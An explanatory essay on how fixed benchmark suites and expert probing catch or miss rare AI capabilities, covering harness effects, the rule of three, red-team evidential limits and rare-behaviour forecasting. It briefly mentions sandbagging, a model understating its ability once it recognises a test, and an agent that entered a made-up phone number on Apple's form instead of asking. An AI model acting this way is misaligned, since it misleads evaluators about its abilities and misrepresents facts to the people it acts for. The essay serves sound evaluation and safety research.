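# Do fixed benchmark suites miss rare AI capabilities that expert probing finds?

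## Fixed benchmarks, expert probing and what makes a capability rare

Companies that build large AI models, and the institutes and researchers who check their claims, test what a model can do in two main ways. A fixed benchmark suite is a set of tasks and scoring rules that evaluators settle in advance and apply the same way to every model. In expert probing, a specialist chooses the tasks and changes them in response to what the model does. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards, so an ability that the tests miss can reach the public before anyone has prepared for it.

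*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of software engineering, is a strict example of a fixed benchmark. An AI agent (a model that can take actions such as running commands and editing files) works through 642 programming tasks under a locked protocol, and a grading program marks each one solved or failed. Nobody changes the test partway through to follow up on an interesting failure.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, used a method much closer to probing. They told an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork: signing certificates, a privacy policy, compliance questionnaires and Apple's review. The agent submitted a breathing-exercise app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it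 ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking the review queue. The researchers checked on the agent daily and intervened five times, but they blamed the agent for only one of those interventions, when it could not find credentials it already had. The study has the features of probing that matter here: the researchers chose a single task because they wanted to learn something, were free to intervene, and read the logs closely instead of using a pass mark. It is not pure probing, because the task stayed the same throughout.

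Evaluators want both fixed suites and expert probing because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Comparing this year's model with last year's, or holding every company to the same threshold, requires comparable numbers. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their kind of test cannot cleanly rank models, since two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. But a suite has to be cheap enough to repeat. When Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, the project cost roughly $20,000. Running hundreds of tasks like that on every new model would be too expensive. A suite's average over many small tasks also describes typical performance, whereas a person worried about misuse wants to know the best the model can do when somebody spends money and removes obstacles.

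### Capability and tendency

A capability is what a model can do under some feasible setup. Researchers often call what it tends to do its propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behavior", including biases, stylistic preferences and value alignment. It takes this definition from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which also models the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. In the standard model of capability, the chance of success on a task only rises with ability. For a propensity, the chance of success is highest within a range and falls off above and below it. For example, a model can be too risk-averse for one task and not risk-averse enough for another.

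In the App Store run, the agent showed a capability by publishing the app. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent entered a made-up one instead of asking, which is evidence about a tendency.

Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated, reasoning that success at the task demonstrates the capability whether or not the agent knew. Failure does not show that the capability is absent, because the model may have refused the task or understated its ability after recognising the test, a behaviour that researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists among its open problems how to infer "rare or suppressed" capabilities that are hard to bring out in a laboratory.

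A rare capability is an ability that appears in few tasks, in few attempts, or only under particular setups. Rare success counts as capability only when it happens far more often than it would by chance, and within a number of attempts that someone could realistically make. Without these conditions, a program that printed random characters would count as skilled at hacking, because it would eventually print a working piece of malware.

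### Every result describes a configuration

Every test of a model runs it through a harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness by three procedures, which determine what the model sees at each step, how the software carries out the model's actions and updates the state of the task, and when the episode ends. The score therefore measures the model and harness together. It also depends on the wording of the prompts and on the attempt budget, which is the number of tries, tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), hours or dollars that the evaluator allows per task.

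Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. On the first SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The scores of six leading models under the standardised harness were all within 4.9 percentage points of each other.

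*SWE-Bench Pro V2* points the other way. It ran three models under three harnesses on all 642 tasks and found that the task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Even these small shares can mean noticeable differences in score. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is at most 0.25, so 0.3% of it corresponds to a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points in average score between harnesses, and 2.7% to one of up to 8 points between models. The model still had a much larger effect than the harness. Both results are probably right, but about different comparisons. The three harnesses all suited programming work, while some of the gaps that Zhang and colleagues collect come from comparing a specialised harness with a general one. The harness also affected token use even where it barely affected the score. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3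 million tokens per solved task under one harness and 2.6 million under another. With a tight attempt budget, a difference like that could change the score.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a problem down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having groups of model instances criticise one another. Further training can also help. According to the institute, researchers have found gains comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

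Two measures follow from this, the elicitation rate and the elicitation gap. The elicitation rate is the probability that one attempt under a given procedure produces the ability or output the tester wants. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this rate is never a property of the model alone, because changing the procedure or scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test run and what it shows with more elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, trace the idea to the AI Security Institute and two independent evaluators, Apollo Research and METR. They conclude that a capability claim that omits the setup is only a claim about a test configuration. Published work often omits the setup. Among the full-text articles they audited on models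 with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on.

### Four ways to escape a suite

The clearest case is an ability that no task in the suite tests. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, two well-known suites, test whether an agent can write and repair code. Even if a model scored full marks on both, its developers would not know whether it could get an app past Apple's reviewers, which is why Kapoor and colleagues chose that task.

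A suite can also miss an ability within its subject because the model succeeds too rarely. If a model finds a working attack on some type of program once in a thousand tries, a suite that runs 500 tries has about a 60% chance of recording no successes. An attacker who can pay for 10,000 tries will almost certainly get a working attack.

A suite can also miss abilities that need a setup it does not provide. Zhang and colleagues cite figures in which GPT-5 solved 46% of the tasks in a small version of SWE-bench with a harness made for software engineering, and 12% with a general-purpose one. Evaluators who had only the general-purpose harness would have missed most of what the model could do, even though the tasks were in the suite.

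Finally, a model may have an ability beyond what a benchmark's hardest task requires. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a collection of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. A model that could also do original research in chemistry would score about the same. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill in software security, "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

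Distinguishing these causes matters because they need different fixes. Running more attempts will not reveal an ability that no task tests, and making a task harder will not reveal an ability that the model can show only with a tool it lacks.

### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a result that wrongly indicates a model lacks a capability, while a false positive wrongly indicates that it has one, including when the model can do the task only in the test. Fixed suites and expert probing each produce both kinds of error, for different reasons.

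A suite gives a false negative when it misses an ability in one of the ways above, and sometimes because of technical problems unrelated to the ability. An agent may hit a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it can query a website. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the harnesses used a different copy of the Node software from the one the grading program used. In 13 trials the agent rebuilt a component, the grading program crashed, and the attempt was lost. The best-known source of false positives is contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data and the model can repeat what it has memorised. Kapoor and colleagues add that contamination can occur without a leak of the exact questions, because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble the test, which raises the score more than the general skill. Treating a narrow suite as a broad one also produces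 false positives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

Specialists return false negatives when they never try the approach that would have worked, do not know the field well enough to recognise a partial success, or run out of time. Their false positives are harder for outsiders to spot. A tester may supply the decisive hint and credit the model with the result, or mistake one lucky success for a dependable skill. An agent with internet access may have looked the answer up. An impressive product can also hide its defects. Carlini's compiler impressed many people because it could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but critics pointed out that it fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would write. Whether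 "the model can build a compiler" is a false positive depends on what counts as a compiler, so Kapoor and colleagues want testers to state the claim before the run.

### Where evaluators disagree

Some researchers argue that fixed suites suffice if they are broad and hard enough. The best quantitative support comes from Kaur, who writes about harmful outputs, but the reasoning also applies to abilities. If a behaviour occurs once in a hundred tries on average, the chance of missing it in 299 tries is below 5%, and many public suites are larger than that. By the same calculation, rarer behaviours require larger suites. Kaur audited eight suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

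Others consider expert probing essential because nobody can write a test for an ability that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies that AI developers publish, has a separate criterion for open-ended red teaming (deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model). One developer acknowledged in its policy that human experts can find emerging risks that benchmarks cannot directly measure. The policy still scored 7% on the criterion because the testing it described covered only harm categories chosen beforehand.

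Others are more sceptical and treat expert findings as anecdotes until someone measures them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether anyone could use it, and that the reports seldom establish what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. It points towards uplift trials, which compare people working with and without an AI system on the same task. The objection is fair when the claim is that a model is dangerous. It has less force when the claim is only that a model can do something, because a success that other testers can reproduce is enough to show that, even if it reveals little about how often the model succeeds or who benefits.

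The last position is that neither method can prove an ability absent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, and that better tools or further training may let it succeed where it previously failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. This conflicts with Kaur's arithmetic less than it seems to, because Kaur bounds how often something happens under a stated procedure, while the sceptics are talking about every procedure that anyone might feasibly try. Enough clean results can make a high rate under the stated procedure very unlikely. How far that finding applies to a better-equipped tester depends on the size of the elicitation gap, which evaluators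 can only estimate by trying harder to draw out the ability.

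## How likely a test suite is to catch a rare capability

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The chance that a test misses the ability because all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of successes. An evaluator who runs enough attempts to expect one success still has about a 37% chance of seeing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes enough attempts to expect three successes.

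The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate p when all n attempts fail. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the evaluator would see at least one success more than 95% of the time. For zero successes in 1,000 attempts, the upper bound is about 0.3%.

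James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

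The bound is the highest rate the data don't rule out, and it can be far above a sensible estimate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a new contrast agent (a substance that makes organs show up on scans) that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) started from what a doctor might have believed beforehand: that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one and very unlikely to be five times worse. With the same 167 patients, their upper bound was 0.11%.

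Evaluators of AI models also have prior knowledge, mostly about what earlier models could do, and it can raise or lower their estimate of how likely a new model is to have an ability. They should be less reassured by a clean result if the previous model already showed traces of the ability. But a new model may resemble its predecessor less than one contrast agent resembles another, so a prior as confident as the doctor's would be hard to justify.

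### A worked example

Suppose an ability is relevant to one task in 5,000, and the model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at such tasks. If evaluators build a suite by drawing 1,000 tasks at random and the model attempts each task once, each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance (1/5,000 × 5%) of producing a success that depends on this ability. The whole suite then has about a 1% chance of producing at least one such success.

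Running every task 20 times raises the chance that the model succeeds at least once on a relevant task to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the chance that the suite records a success to 12%. More attempts cannot raise the chance of a recorded success above 18%, the chance that the suite contains a relevant task.

An expert who tries a relevant task 20 times also has a 64% chance of seeing a success. But the expert may not choose a relevant task, so the expert's overall chance of finding the capability is 64% multiplied by the chance of choosing one. The expert is more likely than the 20-attempt suite to find the capability only if the chance of choosing a relevant task is above about 19%. The threshold for the one-attempt suite is 1.6%.

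| Procedure | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Suite of 1,000 tasks, one attempt each | 1,000 | 1% |
| Suite of 1,000 tasks, 20 attempts each | 20,000 | 12% |
| Expert who certainly looks in the right place | 20 | 64% |
| Expert with a 19% chance of looking there | 20 | 12% |
| Tester who picks one task at random | 20 | 0.01% |

The suite needs 20,000 attempts to reach its 12%, and the expert needs 20. Per attempt, the expert does better if their chance of looking in the right place is above roughly 1 in 5,000, the chance from random guessing. Experts cost more per attempt than automated tests, which raises this threshold. If one expert attempt cost as much as 100 automated ones, the threshold would be about 2%. The best way to divide a testing budget therefore depends on prices as well as skill.

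Evaluators could also use their 20,000 attempts on 20,000 different tasks. That would raise the chance of at least one success from 12% to 18%, because repeated successes on the same task don't increase that chance. But someone would have to write 19,000 more tasks and a way to grade each one.

This assumes that success varies from one attempt to the next, which may be wrong. A model with a 5% success rate might instead succeed every time on one relevant task in 20 and never on the other 19. Repeating a task would then not help. The 20-attempt suite would drop back to a 1% chance of catching the capability, and an expert who tried one relevant task 20 times would have a 5% chance, but an expert who tried 20 different relevant tasks would still have a 64% chance. Real models probably fall between these two cases, so being able to change the task helps even an expert who already knows the right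 area.

Even when a suite records a success, the average score hardly changes. One extra success in 1,000 attempts adds 0.1 percentage points, and one in 20,000 adds 0.005. For a model that solves about half of 1,000 tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in the score) is about 1.6 points. Someone comparing two averages would not notice the ability and would have to look at the results task by task to find it.

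Grading errors then become a problem. If the grading program wrongly passes one attempt in 1,000, a run of 20,000 attempts produces about 20 false successes, while the example ability produces 0.2 real ones on average. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar medical case. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Because the disorder affected only about one baby in 250,000, they put the probability that she had it at 5.3%. A lone success in a large suite deserves similar suspicion until someone has read the log and run the task again.

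### How much evidence a clean result provides

In a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, Kaur uses this arithmetic to measure how much evidence a test for harmful answers can provide. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, for example that it gives harmful answers at a rate p or at half that rate. The test's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one of its results can change the odds between the two hypotheses within a given budget.

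For a developer who wants to show that a model is safe, the best possible result is no harmful answers. That result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ under the worse hypothesis and (1 − p/2)ⁿ under the better one. The first probability divided by the second is the factor by which to multiply the odds on the worse hypothesis. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, the factor is 0.07, so someone who began at 50–50 should then give the worse hypothesis about a 7% chance. If p is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the same person should only drop to 44%.

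According to Kaur, 299 prompts keep the chance of a miss below 5% when the harm rate is 1%, which is almost exactly what the rule of three suggests. At a rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites Kaur audited has 2,100. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit and calculates that a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The ability in the worked example, at one success per 100,000 single attempts, is just below that rate.

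#### When one failure outweighs a clean result

A clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. Kaur calculates a crossing rate at which a clean result and a single harmful answer carry equal weight. For 520 prompts and a comparison between p and half of p, the crossing rate is 0.00133, or about 1 in 750. The clean result carries more weight when p is above this rate, and the harmful answer carries more when p is below it. When p is 1 in 10,000, the harmful answer carries about 26 times as much weight as the clean result, measured in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

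At p = 1%, a single harmful answer in 520 prompts is mild evidence for the safer hypothesis, which predicts between two and three, while the worse hypothesis predicts about five. A clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence in the same direction.

Success and failure differ much more as evidence on a separate question, whether a model can do something at all. Suppose testers reproduce a success using a procedure that almost always works if the model has the ability and gives a false positive 1% of the time if it doesn't. The result multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100. Failing to find a rare ability barely changes the odds. In the worked example, failing all 1,000 single attempts multiplies them by 0.99. This is the best statistical argument for expert probing, although it depends on the testers knowing their false-positive rate.

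#### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

A test can also give more evidence by better distinguishing an unsafe model from an acceptably safe one. Kaur defines q1 as the chance that a testing procedure draws out the harmful behaviour from an unsafe model, and q0 as the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. When n independent trials find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]ⁿ.

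Kaur illustrates the formula with assumed values, not measurements from real campaigns. Suppose an expert campaign's chance of success is q1 = 0.9 under the first hypothesis and q0 = 0.1 under the second. If it finds nothing, the odds of the first hypothesis fall ninefold. Matching that with a fixed benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts if the harm rates under the two hypotheses were 0.1% and 0.05%. If q0 were 0.85 instead, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one failed campaign in the first example. If q1 and q0 were equal, a failed campaign would provide none. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a test is good, since a procedure that reports success against every model cannot distinguish between them.

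For abilities, q0 is the chance that testers report a success from a model that lacks the ability, perhaps because an expert revealed the answer. Careful checking can keep q0 close to zero. For the expert in the worked example, q1 is 64% multiplied by the chance of looking in the right place. If that chance is one half, q1 is 32%, and a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the ability exists by 0.68. Four independent failures would multiply the odds by 0.21.

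Experts are rarely that independent, because they read the same papers and may share the same blind spots. If there is a 50% chance that none of them would think to look in the right place, even an unlimited number of failed campaigns could only halve the odds that the capability exists. Recruiting people with different backgrounds would then help more than running more campaigns with the same kind of expert.

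Kaur also points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial, because the prompts are not independent. A second trial would require another operator starting afresh. To estimate q1, testers would need to record how often the procedure finds the ability in a positive control, a reference model known to have it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell whether an expert's failure to find an ability is strong evidence that the model lacks it.

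#### What the calculation assumes

Fixed benchmarks also violate the assumption of independence, because many of their prompts often come from one template and a model tends to respond similarly to similar prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective sample size, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 290.

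Clustering can reduce a suite's chance of catching a rare ability by more than this suggests. Suppose the 1,000 tasks in the worked example came in 40 families of 25, and an ability was relevant to either all or none of the tasks in a family. The chance that the suite contained a relevant task would fall from 18% to 0.8%. This is an extreme case, but a suite made of variations on a few dozen themes is close to it.

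The test prompts may also differ from the requests a model receives in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, not the deliberate attackers whose requests the benchmarks were meant to imitate. Still, a clean result limits the rate only on tasks like those in the test, and extending that limit to other tasks requires a separate argument.

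The preprint's mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and I don't expect its formulas to be controversial. Its assumed harm rates are much less certain, because developers publish few usable figures. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive methods, including automated search by other models, could find rare behaviours with far fewer trials than a fixed benchmark, for which the number needed scales as 1/p.

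### Forecasting what a small test did not show

A model has far more chances to show a rare behaviour in public use than in any test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about behaviour that is almost impossible to observe during testing. A one-attempt suite misses the ability in the worked example 99% of the time, but that ability would appear about 10,000 times in a billion requests of the same kind.

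Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such events from a small test in which none of them occurred. They use the fact that two prompts may both fail to draw out a behaviour when tried once, even if one has a one in a million chance of doing so and the other a one in a thousand chance. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, which is the elicitation rate for a single prompt. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many answers or, if the behaviour is one exact answer, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to that answer.

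The method uses only the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line and extend it to the much smaller shares that matter in a larger deployment. The choice of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution, and for one of them, the Gumbel, this plot is straight in the tail. The researchers give a plausible reason to expect the Gumbel here, but the main support is that the forecasts often work.

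As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the best in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the method's assumption, it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in prompts. The best prompt in 10,000 would then succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. An evaluator who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have seen the capability.

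Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They generated up to 100,000 prompts per topic and used small subsets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger ones. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten.

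Most of those tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. When no prompt in the small set worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The method is useful as a warning, but it would be weak support for a claim that a model is safe.

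The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they do not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They also depend on only ten data points, and the researchers checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. For rare abilities, the assumption of a shared distribution is the most serious limitation. The suite in the worked example has an 82% chance of containing no relevant task, in which case its ten best results contain no evidence of the ability from which to extrapolate. The method can help with an ability that appears too rarely to show up in a small test, but not with one that the test's tasks or tools never exercise.

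Later work has extended the approach but still has this limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a more efficient way of estimating each prompt's risk with the same kind of forecast. Its test used 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings. The forecast was fitted to 30% of these prompts and had to extrapolate to the other 70%, which stood in for deployment and was only a little over twice as large. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to AI agents, predicting the worst case on new tasks from a small sample of tasks. Agents are closer to the abilities that worry evaluators most, but each attempt can take hours, so small probabilities take a long time to measure.

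Evaluators can also search for the behaviour directly, by optimising prompts or training the model further. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can turn up cases too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kind of prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that searching for extreme failures shows where a model fails but not how likely such a failure is in use. Its method, RARETRAP, is designed to provide both by defining a reference distribution of prompts in advance. Expert probing has the same limitation, because a success does not show how often the behaviour occurs until someone repeats the trial under a fixed procedure.

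## Whether ordinary scores predict unusual abilities

If a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between models, evaluators can measure those abilities with a fixed suite of well-chosen tasks and predict how a model will perform on tasks outside the suite. This is the best theoretical argument for fixed suites, since a suite often has no task that requires a given rare ability.

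### How factor analysis works

The evidence comes mostly from factor analysis, which psychologists developed more than a century ago to find the abilities behind people's test results. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmark tasks as the questions.

The analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers put the columns on a common scale, so that each entry shows how far a model scored above or below the benchmark's average. They calculate how strongly the columns correlate, then look for a single number per model, the general factor, that reproduces as much of the table as possible when multiplied by a weight for each benchmark.

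The residual is the difference between a model's actual score and this prediction. If a model's general score implies 60% on a coding benchmark and the model gets 75%, its residual is 15 points. Researchers can search the residuals for a second factor, then a third. To decide when to stop, they often run the same analysis on random numbers and keep only the factors larger than those found in the random numbers. Principal component analysis is similar but doesn't try to separate what benchmarks share from what is specific to each.

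### How much one factor explains

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put the share at almost 70% in another collection of results, although up to three components were larger than chance would produce. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a share of 81.5% for 83 models on six kinds of creative task. The share was 85.5% on tasks graded by a language model and 73.6% on tasks graded by a formula, so bias in the language model's grading may account for some of the agreement.

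*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a smaller share. The first component accounts for about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The second is borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at operating software and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

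These shares depend heavily on which models the researchers include. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different subjects, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost anything. Suppose general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of three units, and ability specific to a benchmark with a standard deviation of one. General ability then accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance. Among the newest models from the leading companies, the standard deviation of general ability might be only one unit, and its share would fall to half. Evaluators deciding whether to release a new model are usually comparing models more like this second group.

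Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each model with one number in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They modelled a score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

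A formula that explains 71% of the variance in scores can still make large errors. The standard deviation of its errors is √0.29, or 54%, of the standard deviation of the scores. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, a typical error is about 11 points. The researchers also fitted the formula to these same scores, so its predictions for a new benchmark would probably be worse.

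Some of the prediction errors form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on more than text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's coding advantage had lasted through most generations, while its shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking.

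### Why scores rise together

Whether a general factor can predict an untested ability depends on why the factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want them all and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world they would be little help in predicting an ability that nobody had benchmarked.

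Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would check whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. The creativity results don't settle the question either, because scores on six kinds of creative task can correlate with one another without correlating with general ability.

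*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. So even if there is a large general factor, a model could still have some abilities that no benchmark covers.

### ADeLe: a profile instead of a single number

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates each task on 18 demands, from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five are areas of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. A task based on a story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware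 that Anne has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

To estimate a model's ability on one dimension, the researchers take the questions on which no other dimension has a higher demand and plot the model's success rate against the level of demand. They fit an S-shaped curve and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this level was 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. The 18 levels form the model's ability profile. In a simplified four-dimension example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is 4 and the model's ability there is only 2. Unlike a factor score,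 the profile does not change when researchers add other models to the study.

The researchers trained a separate statistical classifier on each model's results to estimate from a task's 19 ratings how likely the model is to succeed. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen task the model solves than to a randomly chosen one it fails. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

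| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The researchers trained a language model to predict success from the text of each question. It matched ADeLe on familiar tasks but averaged only 0.69 on new benchmarks, so the ratings predict success on new material better than the wording does. Microsoft's blog post *ADeLe* reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

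The predictions get worse mainly for reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the 20 benchmarks, which cover only some combinations of demands and have too few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. But evaluators looking for unusual abilities are most interested in strange combinations and very hard tasks.

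A classifier that used only a task's length, its unfamiliarity and how hard its answer was to guess still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Some of ADeLe's accuracy therefore comes from general features that make any question harder, and these features wouldn't help anyone find a specific hidden skill.

### Why good average predictions can miss outliers

A general factor might predict an ability that appears because a model has improved at everything. Abilities much stronger than the model's overall level implies are harder to predict. These are large residuals by definition, and every figure so far measures how well the predictions work on average.

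If 39 of 40 benchmarks correlated perfectly and the last was unrelated to them, the general factor would explain 97.5% of the variance but would not predict the last benchmark at all. If researchers had left that benchmark out, the factor would explain 100% of the variance, and they would have no sign that anything was wrong.

The AUROC has the same limitation. If a model solves 5,000 tasks and a classifier ranks the 50 most surprising successes below every failure, those 50 can lower the AUROC by at most 0.01, because they are only 1% of the successes.

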